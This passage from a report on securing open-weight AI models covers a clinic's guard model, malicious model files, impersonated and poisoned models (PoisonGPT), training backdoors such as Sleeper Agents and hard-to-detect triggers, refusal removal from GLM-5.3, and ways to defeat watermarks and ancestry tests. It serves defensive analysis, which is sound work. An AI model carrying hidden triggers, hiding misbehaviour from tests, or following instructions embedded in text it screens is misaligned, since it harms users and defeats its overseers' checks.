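| Filters | A guard on questions and answers, with a written policy | A clinician for the policy, an IT contractor for the software |
| Limit on attempts | A cap on messages, and a pause after repeated flags | The IT contractor |
| Monitoring | Secure logs, and a weekly review of flagged conversations | A nurse or practice manager |
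| Correction | A saved set of test questions to run before every change | The clinician and the contractor |
| Withdrawal | A switch that turns the model off and shows a telephone number | Whoever is on duty |

None of this is technically difficult, but much of it depends on one contractor. If the contractor leaves, the filter will probably keep running without anyone updating it or checking for corrections to the main model, and the clinic may not notice for months.

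The policy needs the most thought, because a parent who asks for the maximum safe dose of a children's medicine and a patient who has just taken too much may use almost the same words. The clinic wants the model to answer the parent from an approved leaflet and direct the patient to emergency help at once. A rule against "discussing overdoses" would treat them alike, so the policy should describe both cases. The prepared reply should include an emergency number. François and colleagues warn that a standard refusal can itself do harm in a high-risk situation.

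False alarms could easily overwhelm the staff. If the clinic receives 500 messages a day and two are urgent, a guard that catches 90% of urgent messages but wrongly flags 5% of the others will raise about 25 false alarms for every two correct ones. At the 0.06% false alarm rate that Llama Guard 3 achieved on mathematics and science questions, there would be about two false alarms a week. Medical questions are much closer to the borderline, so the clinic should measure the rate on its own messages before deciding who will review the flags.

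Safety guards do not reliably check whether medical advice is true. *CourtGuard* found that one test set gave the label "safe" to a claim that cinnamon and raw eggs can help regulate blood sugar. A guard trained or graded on such labels could learn to pass similar advice. A separate tool can compare each answer with the clinic's leaflets. François and colleagues list one such tool for medicine, Lynx, but its 70 billion parameters and non-commercial licence may rule it out for a small private clinic.

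The guard may also be vulnerable to instructions in the text it examines. When OpenAI tested the models with user messages designed to elicit a forbidden reply, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the original gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI ran these tests in ordinary chat, not while the guard was classifying text, so they do not measure how often it would fail as a filter. The results are still a good reason not to open a patient's record on the guard's approval alone. The patient portal should control who can see which record, regardless of what either model writes.

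The clinic could avoid some of this work by renting an open model from a company that hosts it, but the patients' messages would then leave the clinic. François and colleagues mention a compromise called PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites a question without the private details before sending it to a hosted model.

### Files that run code

The clinic has to download and open the model before any filter can help, and some model files can run programs as they load. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding data in memory. Those instructions can include commands to run other software, so an attacker can hide a command that copies passwords or installs a back door, and it will run even if nobody ever asks the model a question.

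Hugging Face's Safetensors format removes this risk from the weights file. The file contains only blocks of numbers and a short index of their names, sizes and positions, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. Recent versions of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, also restrict by default what a pickle file can do.

A safe file format protects only against code in the file itself. Some models come with separate Python files that the user has to run, and those can contain any code. The loading software may also have flaws. The format doesn't limit what the model writes once it is running.

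Scanners check files for dangerous commands and known malware before anyone opens them. Hugging Face scans uploaded files. A clean result is useful, but it means only that the scanner recognised nothing harmful. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had missed. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and corrupted the data that followed the harmful command, so the command ran before the loading software reached the error.

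Datasets, like model files, can carry attacks. The intruder who broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset. A careful operator therefore opens any new download on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or patient records.

### Copies under a trusted name

A file can be free of malicious code and still contain an altered model. In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT, an open model from EleutherAI that it had edited to give a false answer about who first walked on the Moon. The model otherwise behaved almost normally. The company then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. A scanner would have found nothing wrong because the false answer was in the weights.

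Cryptographic signing can reveal such a substitution. The publisher's software first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The publisher then uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash, and anyone can check it with a matching public key:

verify(public key, hash of file, signature) = valid or invalid

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. It does not show that the model is safe, that its training data was clean, that the publisher is honest, or that the key belongs to the organisation the user has in mind. Mithril Security could have produced a valid signature for "EleuterAI". The clinic has to get the real publisher's public key from a source it already trusts, such as the publisher's website.

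An unsigned hash gives weaker protection than a signed one. If it appears on the same page as the download, an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too, so a matching hash shows only that the file arrived undamaged.

Signatures are especially awkward for small operators, who often use compressed copies that fit on cheaper hardware. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. The clinic can compress the official file itself or trust whoever made the smaller copy. A signature from that person shows who made the copy, but not whether they changed anything else.

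### Behaviour planted in training

The trigger for a backdoor can be as simple as an odd phrase, and the publisher may not know that the backdoor exists. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly depended on model size, so large training sets offered little protection. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a more harmful behaviour might take more documents.

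Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. If the trigger is five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. More training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

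Backdoor detectors look for signs other than the trigger itself. Some search for short inputs that change the model's behaviour unusually sharply. Finding one gives the operator good evidence of a problem, which can then be tested directly, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a trigger of a kind it did not cover. Other detectors use probes to detect unusual activations. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect with high accuracy when its sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Researchers had deliberately built those models with backdoors, and the probes worked while the models were running, so they could raise an alarm but could not show in advance that a file was safe.

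Testing a model by its answers also has a theoretical limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no practical number of queries will reveal. Under those assumptions, no practical test that looks only at answers can rule out a backdoor in every model. The result does not show that real backdoors are this well hidden.

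| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | The weights file contains no code to run | Other files, flaws in the loader, the model's behaviour |
| Scan | The scanner recognised no known threat | New or disguised threats, altered weights |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the key-holder is trustworthy and the model safe |
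| Backdoor test | The test found no trigger of the kinds it can detect | Other triggers, including ones planted to avoid the test |

All four checks also apply to the guard, because it is a downloaded model. A backdoored guard could let through any message that contained its trigger.

Since no test can rule out a backdoor, the clinic should limit what one could do. It can run both models on a computer with no outgoing internet connection and give the main model access only to the record of the patient who is logged in. A hidden instruction to send records to an outsider could then reach only that patient's record and would have no connection to send it over. These limits would not stop a backdoor that changed the advice about a medicine, so a clinician would have to check the answers that could do serious harm.

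## Staged release, hosting platforms and tracing copies

A clinic can check a downloaded model only after someone has published it. Before that, the developer decides who gets access, in what form and when. The developer can keep some of a host's controls for longer by releasing the model in stages.

### Steps between closed and open

*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) describes release as a gradient from closed to open. The table covers four steps a developer can take before or instead of publishing weights.

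| Step | What the developer can learn | What it can stop | When that power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited testing | Faults that chosen testers find | Any tester's access | When access widens |
| Hosted access before weights | How many kinds of customer use the model | Requests, accounts or the whole service | When the weights come out, except on its own service |
| Gated download | Who asked for a copy, and why | New downloads | For each recipient, when the download finishes |
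| Split deployment | How often each user runs the model | Any user's access to the missing layers | When someone rebuilds those layers |

Limited testing usually takes place on the developer's own servers, so the developer keeps all six of a host's controls, but it learns mainly about the problems its testers thought to look for. When the developer opens the hosted model to ordinary customers, it also learns about uses that nobody planned for, and it can still change the safeguards or delay releasing the weights.

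A developer that plans to publish weights can also sell fine-tuning during this period and deliberately leave the training data unscreened, to see how people would modify the model. Casper and colleagues reason that malicious customers would then have little incentive to disguise their data. That seems right for impatient customers, but someone who knows that the weights are coming can wait and work in private, so a hosted trial probably reveals careless misuse better than planned misuse.

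With a gated download, people must apply for the files. On Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration page that reproduces an application form for Z.ai's partners, visitors log in and accept conditions, and a person reviews each request. But approved applicants get a complete copy, and the gate cannot stop them from sharing it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 200 recipients each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

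Split deployment is meant to avoid this by keeping part of the model on the developer's server. A language model computes in successive layers, and the user downloads most of them while the developer keeps the rest. For every token, the user's computer runs its layers, sends the resulting activations to the server and waits for the server to run the others. The developer can count requests and cut off a user, whose downloaded layers are useless alone.

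Splitting a model between a user's machine and a server slows it down. If each token requires a 50-millisecond exchange with the server, a 300-token answer takes 15 seconds longer than it would on one machine. Security is also doubtful, because a user can study the data sent to and from the server and train substitutes for the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of a model. Researchers do not yet know how the difficulty of reconstruction rises with the size of the model or the share of it that stays hidden. Most research on splitting had other aims, such as fitting large models onto small devices or keeping users' words private from the developer.

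A split model also isn't open-weight in the usual sense, since nobody can run it without the developer. It wouldn't help a hospital that wanted a model no supplier could discontinue.

Casper and colleagues discuss two unusual options. Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure processors, which many smaller organisations could not afford. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. The developer could publish an encrypted model but keep the ability to encrypt its inputs, so users would need the developer's help every time they ran it. Current software can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion.

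### Z.ai's eleven days

Z.ai combined several of these steps when it released GLM-5.3. The Italian technology firm Noze quotes Z.ai's 14 August announcement in its August article *GLM-5.3*: "We will release the weights in two weeks after launch."

In the meantime the model ran as a hosted service. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai planned to share it first with selected launch partners and reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, also lists ordinary subscriptions and a paid API, so the restrictions probably applied more to hacking than to the model as a whole.

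The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 25 August, three days early by Noze's count, so the delay lasted 11 days. By then, Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training came with the weights. The release also made the trusted access programme mostly ineffective, because anyone could now download the abilities it reserved for verified users. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model.

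Even so, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told The Standard that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying the release of a model's weights before. Such a delay would have been unusual outside China too, since Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of the ten model families they surveyed, several of them American.

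It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card describes its benchmark settings in great detail but not what the safety tests found or what the company changed as a result. CAISI and Anthropic both published their assessments weeks after the weights came out.

Z.ai had also promised a release date before testing was complete. Özcan and colleagues propose instead that a developer widen access in stages, only when it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks. A bad test result would then stop the next stage. Two weeks gave Z.ai time to strengthen refusals, but in the public statements included in these accounts, it did not name a result that would have led it to keep the weights private.

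The delay looks even weaker given the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Z.ai had already published Flash's weights while the main model's were still to come, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. Anthropic later used Flash to build its $20.40 attack on Chrome.

The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a head start. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. But eleven days is probably too short for most fixes to reach users. OpenAI and Anthropic, by comparison, require organisations to stay registered for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking.

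DeepLearning.AI's article suggests that the alarm over open models may exceed the threat. It cites joint American and British tests from July, in which Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with safeguards off, averaged 20 such successes. These results were reasonable evidence about Kimi K3 but a poor guide to the next model, GLM-5.3, which completed dozens of exploits when Anthropic ran the same benchmark.

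### A licence for very large firms

GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word and adds one condition, as Noze explains in a later article, also called *GLM-5.3*. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if both of these are true:

- It sells access to the model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
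- It and its affiliates had revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out. Companies are exempt if they build the model into specific features of their own products or only pass requests to a model someone else hosts. Flash has a plain MIT licence with no such condition.

The clause covers few companies beyond the largest cloud providers, which are more likely than most hosts to have customer checks and filters already. A small firm that sells an altered version to strangers falls below the threshold, and the licence expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative works. The clause may serve Z.ai's business as much as safety, since Z.ai could also use a review with no fixed scope to keep a powerful competitor from selling the model.

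A licence also works only if someone notices a breach and can act on it. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's models, which Chinese military users allegedly worked with even though the licence prohibited it. A large cloud company will probably comply because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous user has little reason to.

### What a platform can remove

Even after weights are public, most people rely on a company to distribute the files or run the model for them. Solaiman, who heads global policy at Hugging Face, distinguishes between a model that is available and one that people can use. She asked a conference audience who had used a language model through a text box and who had run one themselves, and far fewer had run one.

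She says that whether people use an available model depends on whether they can afford the computing, whether the interface is convenient, and whether the model is useful to them, for instance in their own language. Meta's Llama 3 405B is available to everyone but costs too much for many people to run, which excludes some researchers and some harmful users. ChatGPT is closed but very easy to use, and the man who blew up a Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in January 2025 used it while planning the attack. A platform that removes a ready-made harmful model can therefore make misuse harder for people with little skill, even though it cannot remove copies people already have.

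Hugging Face can remove models that break its content policy, but Casper and colleagues say that platforms of this size can struggle to identify violations reliably. They cite a 2025 report by Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media, who found that users had moved more than 5,000 models for making images of real people without their consent to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, banned the models. In November 2026 Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Hugging Face appeared to be hosting many models that could be used for cyberattacks.

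Part of the problem is volume, since users may upload thousands of models a day. Malware scans do not show whether a model's behaviour breaks a rule, so the platform has to run each model and judge. That judgement is fairly easy for a model made to imitate a particular person. It is harder for a general model that complies with every request, which both a security researcher and a criminal might want. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered models that are openly labelled as such, which suggests that it does not treat missing refusals alone as a violation.

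Removing an official file also becomes less effective within days. By 2 September, eight days after the weights came out, Noze had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of Flash. People had downloaded one outside developer's compressed copies another 74,544 times. The model card now lists 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. These figures do not show how many people have a copy. But to remove the model, a platform would have to take down dozens of files, and it would miss any whose uploader had not named GLM-5.3 as the parent.

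### Companies that sell access

A company that runs an open model for customers has a host's controls, though it can choose not to use them. A platform that only distributes the model's files lacks those controls.

Abliteration.ai, the startup that sells an altered GLM-5.3, offers several open models with their refusals removed through a web browser or API. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a September 2026 TechCrunch report, says customers can use a moderation layer to set up their own guardrails. The company was working on ways to prevent violence but had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

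A filter that the customer controls can help a security firm keep its own tests within bounds, but it won't stop a customer who wants to attack someone. Identity checks would do more to prevent this, and they would suit a business that sells to security professionals, many of whom can prove where they work. Devon, one of the founders, argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do so that they can "move as fast as possible". That argument would be more convincing if the company verified that its customers were defenders. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares altered models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Some security companies value such a service for simulating attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

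Z.ai's licence does not help here, because a startup's revenue is far below $10 billion. A cloud company that rents processors to such a service could set its own conditions, but to enforce them it would need to identify the model a customer was running, even if the customer had renamed it.

### Marks in the text and marks in the weights

One way to make a model recognisable is to mark it. The simplest marks, often called watermarks, go into the text as the model writes it. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, and it slightly raises the probability of every token in the favoured half. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and compare the total with chance:

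z = (favoured tokens − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

T is the number of tokens in the text, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured tokens exceeds the count expected by chance. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured ones. If a text of that length contains 140, z is about 5.7, a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 100 million times.

This kind of watermark works for a hosted model because the host runs the code that favours certain tokens. Users who download a model run that code themselves and can replace it with the ordinary version. The watermark doesn't change the weights, so text generated with the ordinary code has no watermark to detect.

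A more durable mark has to be in the weights. Some developers train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, which they can later try on a suspect model. Others change the weights themselves by a tiny amount in a secret pattern. In a simplified version, the developer adds ε to some of the n weights and subtracts it from the others, following a list, s, of +1s and −1s. To check a suspect copy, it compares the copy with the unmarked original:

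score = Σ sᵢ × (copy's weightᵢ − original weightᵢ)

The mark contributes nε to the score. Changes that someone else made to the weights also contribute, but if they have nothing to do with the secret pattern they mostly cancel out, leaving roughly σ√n, where σ is their typical size. The mark therefore stands out by a ratio of:

ε√n ÷ σ

With a billion weights, a mark a thousandth as large as the other changes would still stand out by a ratio of about 32. If compression made the other changes ten times larger, the ratio would fall to about 3, which is too low for confidence when checking many models.

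In practice, marks have survived less well than this calculation suggests. Casper and colleagues report that marks meant to make a model's text identifiable can become undetectable after fine-tuning, compression, merging or pruning (removing some of the weights). Some marks in the weights have resisted considerable efforts to remove them, but a skilled attacker can defeat them by combining several kinds of change. Distillation also defeats them, because the new model has its own weights. No standard test shows which marks survive a realistic sequence of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. Developers also face a trade-off, because a stronger mark is easier to find and more likely to affect the model's answers.

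A mark in a public model identifies the model but not the person using it, because everyone downloads the same file. In a gated release, a developer could give each of 20 testers a copy marked with a different pattern and, if a copy leaked, find out whose it was. Testers who wanted to avoid being identified could average their copies. If all 20 did so, each pattern would shrink to a twentieth of its strength, and the ratio of 32 in the example would fall to 1.6.

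### Testing whether two models are related

Comparing two models' weights can also show that the models are related, even if nobody has marked the weights. Casper and colleagues cite 2025 statistical tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Nikolic and colleagues that check whether two models were trained independently.

Zhu and colleagues' main idea is that the order of the small calculating units in a model's layer is arbitrary. A layer contains thousands of these units, and rearranging them along with their connections would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random numbers, so similar units in two models that began separately are unlikely to be in the same positions. A fine-tuned copy, however, starts from its parent's weights and largely keeps the parent's order.

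The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are independent, the pairs come out in random order. If one is a copy of the other, the first unit tends to pair with the first, the second with the second, and so on. Even with only ten units, the chance that random pairing would put all of them in matching order is:

1 ÷ 10! ≈ 1 in 3.6 million

Real layers have so many units that the result can be overwhelming even when a good number of them do not match.

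The test produces a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match at least this closely. Whoever runs the test sets the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At a threshold of 1%, one independent pair in a hundred will look related. Researchers have to measure the rate of missed relationships, because it depends on how much the copy has changed. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Fine-tuning on a large amount of text did not hide the relationship.

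A 1% false alarm rate would be far too high for a whole platform, because comparing one new upload with 200,000 existing models would produce about 2,000 false matches. To keep the chance of even one false match below 1%, the platform would need a threshold of about one in 20 million. The test can meet that threshold for a close copy, so the amount of computing required is probably the bigger obstacle. Comparing two models takes little computing, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, with more needed every day.

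Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its units, which defeats the simple version of the test. Zhu and colleagues devised another version that looks for units with matching activations regardless of their position, and it can also compare models with different architectures. They cannot prove its false alarm rate mathematically, although it behaved as expected in their experiments. Casper and colleagues still list deliberate disguise as an unsolved problem.

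Merged models are difficult to trace for a different reason. A model made by averaging the weights of two others has two parents and may well look related to both. Most existing methods assume a single parent, and none can accurately measure how much each parent contributed. That matters if only one parent has a restrictive licence or a known fault.

A test that compares weights can't detect distillation. The student model starts from its own random weights and learns from the teacher's answers, so there is no reason to expect its units to be in the same order as the teacher's. The test would find the two models independent, which would be correct in a narrow sense, even if the student had learned most of its abilities from the teacher. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) that works from a model's outputs and might help.

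An ancestry test narrows down which models a platform or cloud company needs to look at more closely, but even when the match is certain, someone still has to test how the model behaves. A descendant of GLM-5.3 could be a compressed copy, a model for summarising medical notes, or one whose maker has removed its refusals.

### Proof of training

An ancestry test can show where a model came from but not how its developer trained it. Proof of training would use cryptography to show this. The developer would publish a certificate that anyone could check, proving that a particular set of weights came from a particular training process without revealing the data. Buyers could then verify, for example, that the developer had left out a certain class of documents or applied a certain safety method, instead of relying on the developer's claims. Such proofs currently take too much computation to be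 practical, because they must cover a calculation involving billions of weights and trillions of pieces of data. Current methods also handle only simple properties, such as whether the training data included a given document, while many safety methods are hard to define precisely enough to prove. Casper and colleagues expect proof of training to be useful for safety only in niche applications, even if it comes to require less computation. A certificate would also apply only to the exact weights it described, so anyone who fine-tuned the model would need a new one.

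## What a safeguard for a downloadable model has to achieve

Platforms can take down some copies of a released model, and ancestry tests can identify others, but what a private copy will do for its owner depends on the safeguards in its weights. A developer who claims that such a safeguard works should be able to show that it meets five requirements.

### Five requirements

| Requirement | How to test it |
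|---|---|
| It works after the user deletes every external part | Load only the weights, using ordinary software with no filter, login or standing instructions |
| It holds against several kinds of tampering, up to a stated cost | Give a skilled team a budget and report its most successful attempt |
| It holds when the user adds search tools | Let the altered model browse the web and read documents |
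| It leaves ordinary ability intact | Compare the model with an unprotected version on written work, neighbouring subjects and later fine-tuning |
| Outsiders can check it | Have an independent group repeat the tests and publish the results |

The first test takes minutes and rules out query filters, account bans and text watermarks, however useful those are to honest operators.

An estimate of what tampering requires should include data and expertise as well as computing. Testers should try other ways of modifying the model besides fine-tuning, because a defence against one kind of change can fail against another.

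The search test needs a comparison with what people could do anyway. Suppose B is the score on a set of realistic tasks for someone with a search engine but no model, U is the score with an unprotected model and the same search engine, and A is the score with the protected model after tampering. Then:

share of protection left = 1 − (A − B) ÷ (U − B)

If B is 40, U is 70 and A is 60, a third of the protection is left. If U is barely higher than B, the unprotected model adds almost nothing to what a search engine provides, so the safeguard has little to prevent.

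Tests of ordinary ability should include the subjects closest to the dangerous one, where the safeguard is most likely to damage the model's ability. They should also check whether an honest operator can still adapt the model, since that is often the reason for choosing open weights. Outsiders can judge the results only if the developer publishes the pass mark before testing begins, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss.

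### Where the requirements conflict

The hardest conflict is between resisting tampering and preserving the model's ordinary abilities. In cybersecurity, a safeguard that durably removed the knowledge attackers need would also make the model worse at defence. The conflict is milder in biology, where most users never ask about the dangerous material, though a virologist would notice the loss. Spectral deformation creates a different problem because it obstructs all fine-tuning, including legitimate fine-tuning by a hospital.

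Search tools make this harder because they can give a filtered model documents about the dangerous subject. A developer might add circuit breaking to stop the model from using them, but an honest researcher who gave it a paper on that subject would then get poor answers too.

Outside checking can also help attackers. They can learn what the model is missing from a published list of filtered terms, and use a published set of training documents to restore it. The developer could show these details only to trusted testers, but then everyone else has to rely on them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But government reviewers may be unable to publish much of what they find.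 A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, budget and scores and keep the dangerous data private.

Maiwald and colleagues describe training a model so that the developer can remove dangerous knowledge before release, which might ease the conflict over ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls work of this kind by his company and AE Studio promising. Such a method would still have to pass the tampering and search tests.

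### What an attack costs in computing

A rule of thumb gives a rough lower estimate of the computing an attacker needs:

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 300 million tokens on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. The estimate below assumes that a processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, that the first run succeeds, and that the data and software are free. The second column repeats the estimate for a model with 50 billion active parameters. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only these active weights.

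| | 6.9 billion parameters | 50 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on one processor | 8.6 hours | 62.5 hours |
| Cost | $17 | $125 |
| Cost if the attacker needs 35 times as much computing | $600 | $4,400 |

Real attacks cost more than the third row suggests. The $200 estimate for the attack on the filtered models is about 12 times the table's figure. Anthropic used 2,200 processor hours to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, about 35 times the 62.5 hours in the table. This comparison is loose because removing refusals differs from teaching a model a missing subject, but it suggests how much failed runs and inefficient software can add.

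A very large model also won't fit on one processor. At two bytes each, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and training needs extra memory on top of that. The attacker has to rent many processors at once and know how to divide the work among them. This takes more skill, but it doesn't have to add much to the total processor time.

Even so, the cost of computing can't be the main barrier. At the rates in the table, an attacker would have to train the model with 50 billion active parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens to spend $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch on less than a quarter as many tokens. To impose that cost, a safeguard would have to make one subject take more data to restore than they used to train a whole model.

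Data and skill are more promising barriers. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, more than 10,000 times the $17 in the table. An attacker would not have to repeat all of that work, but would still need to find relevant documents, recognise the wrong ones and tell whether the altered model's answers were correct. Someone who knows little biology would struggle to judge the answers, even with unlimited computing power.

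Neither barrier is permanent. AI agents are getting better at writing and running training code, so an attacker may soon need less engineering skill. Data stops being an obstacle once somebody publishes a suitable dataset. Both barriers disappear for everyone else when somebody shares the altered weights. Developers should therefore be careful about which training materials they publish with a safeguard.

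### The weakest available model

A safeguard that nobody could remove might still protect the public only briefly. An attacker has no reason to break it if an equally capable model is available without it, or if training such a model has become affordable. The period of protection is therefore the shortest of three times:

protection time = min(time to undo the safeguard, time until an equal model appears without it, time until an attacker can afford to train one)

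Falling costs shorten the first and third. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold a year, while the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.4 times a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of training an equally capable model by a factor of about 4.2 each year. Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on genetic sequences, cost an estimated $10 million to train. After four years at the combined rate, training an equally capable model would cost about $32,000, or about $2.6 million if only the hardware improved.

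The same rates show how strong a safeguard has to be today to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years:

cost to break it today = $10,000 × (yearly fall in cost)³

That is about $27,000 with the hardware improvement alone and about $740,000 at the combined rate. The $200 attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models is too cheap by a factor of about 140 in the first case and 3,700 in the second. The second figure is probably too pessimistic, because much of the threefold yearly improvement comes from better ways to design and train new models, and an attacker who starts with released weights is working with an old design.

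Larger models might be harder to alter. If the cost of breaking a safeguard rises with the number of parameters, N, raised to some power k, then:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

A k of 1 means that the cost rises in proportion to model size. If the cost is $200 at 7 billion parameters, k must be at least 1.07 for it to reach $27,000 at 700 billion, and at least 1.78 for it to reach $740,000. Nobody has published a measurement of k for large language models. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models needed three to six times as much computing to restore viral knowledge when they were 4.6 times as large, which implies a k between about 0.7 and 1.2. If language models behave similarly, size alone might barely raise the cost to the $27,000 needed on the optimistic assumption, and would leave it well short of $740,000.

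The more immediate problem is that other developers may offer capable models with weaker safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because the model might help people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's updated R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general ability index. They caution that the index does not measure the abilities that worried Anthropic, but R1 would still have been a plausible option for an attacker looking for a less protected model.

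Suppose ten developers publish equally capable models and each has a 90% chance of adopting a strong safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that all ten adopt it is 35% (0.9¹⁰). A common standard raises that chance, but a single developer who doesn't follow it can still release a model without the safeguard for anyone to download.

This argument is right about equally capable models released at the same time, but real developers are months apart. If the only developer without a safeguard is eight months behind, the others' safeguards can protect the public for up to eight months. The models also have to be compared on the dangerous subject. A rival model that is just as good at writing and mathematics does not make a biology filter useless unless it also has the biology knowledge that the filtered model lacks.

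The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. If they repaired a fifth of the remaining software flaws each month, 41% of the flaws would be left after four months and 11% after ten. Extending a delay from four months to ten would therefore be valuable in cybersecurity, provided that defenders had access to a model good enough to find the flaws. The extra six months would achieve much less if the defence were a vaccine programme that took five years. If a safeguard delayed every new generation of models by six months, defenders would have that lead each time.

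### Marginal risk and where to measure it from

The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two possible futures:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Without the release, people could still use search engines, textbooks, jailbroken hosted models and existing open-weight models. Somebody else might also publish a similar model a few months later. In that case, the release makes the danger arrive a few months earlier but does not cause all the harm that follows.

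Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. This argument is convincing when a new model is no better than those already in circulation, because withholding it would deprive honest users without taking anything from attackers. It is much less convincing for a model well ahead of every open rival, because releasing that model would make new abilities freely available, and later developers could then treat them as already in circulation.

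Small increases in risk can also add up across releases. If each release makes an attack 5% more likely than the one before, every developer can truthfully call its increase small, but after ten releases an attack is 63% more likely (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI on these grounds for comparing gpt-oss with existing models, which they call "a moving target". The criticism is fair but incomplete, because OpenAI also judged the model against its own High level of risk. A fixed limit like this prevents the gradual increase, as long as outsiders know what the limit is.

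A developer should report how a new model compares with the best open-weight models available now and with a danger level that stays the same from release to release. A model could be no more dangerous than existing open models and still exceed that level, if earlier developers had already published something dangerous. Withholding the new model would then achieve little on its own, and money would be better spent on protections outside the model.

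### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

These disagreements became a public dispute in July 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that members of Congress, alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, had proposed requiring a "kill switch" for AI models, and that the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open models. Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. The updated list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

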